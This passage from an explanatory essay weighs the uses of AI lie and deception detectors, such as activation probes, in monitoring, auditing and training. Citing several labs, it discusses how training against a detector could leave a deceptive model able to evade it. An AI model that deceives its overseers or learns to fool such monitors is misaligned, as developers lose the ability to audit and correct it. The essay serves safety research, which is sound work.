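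The same commenter's description implies that publishing a successful training method is risky, because laboratories may adopt it before anyone has checked for evasion. Nanda expects adoption to be slow, since using activations in frontier training would complicate expensive and delicate infrastructure. Another commenter thinks the necessary changes would take a few days. The speed of adoption would determine how much time researchers have to find problems, but outsiders can't inspect the infrastructure to settle the disagreement.

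### Monitoring and training

Shallow Review's *Lie and deception detectors* lists several uses for a detector. It can flag suspicious behaviour in tests or deployment, or help audit a model before release. It can also be used in training to reduce deception, which is the only one of these uses that changes the model's parameters.

The claim that this work does little to advance capabilities is therefore most convincing for monitoring. Monitoring affects capabilities only indirectly, by speeding up deployment or by helping developers learn from the alerts how to improve the next model.

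Monitoring with probes is already practical. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built probes to detect misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. These systems show that probes can take little enough compute to use on frontier models. They don't show that probes catch lies, because they don't target deception by the model.

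Anthropic describes a use of training that doesn't require a better product. A hypothetical "truth serum" would turn a model into an honest version of itself but also make it worse at coding and unwilling to write fiction. The developer could keep selling the original and use the honest copy to audit it. The lost capabilities would hardly matter, because no customer would use the copy. The audit would work only if the copy still represented what the original knew about its own goals and conduct, and the training might change that.

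FAR.AI suggests using detectors in training to check more than a model's ordinary replies. A developer could ask the model whether it had answered as the user would want if fully informed, fill in "yes" as its reply, and see whether the detector flags that "yes" as a lie. This could reveal deception that contains no false statement. It would require detectors that work on words the model didn't choose and stay reliable under training pressure, and FAR.AI says the research "is not there yet".

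Training could bring the larger gain in both honesty and capability, but it could also make the detector unreliable. *goodfire and training on interpretability* notes that Goodfire's plan would separate a training update into meaningful components and choose which to apply, rather than penalise whatever a detector flags, but leaves open whether this structural difference is enough to protect the detector.

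Researchers can't fully control how developers use their work. If one team publishes a probe as a monitor, another team can subtract the probe's score from a reward.
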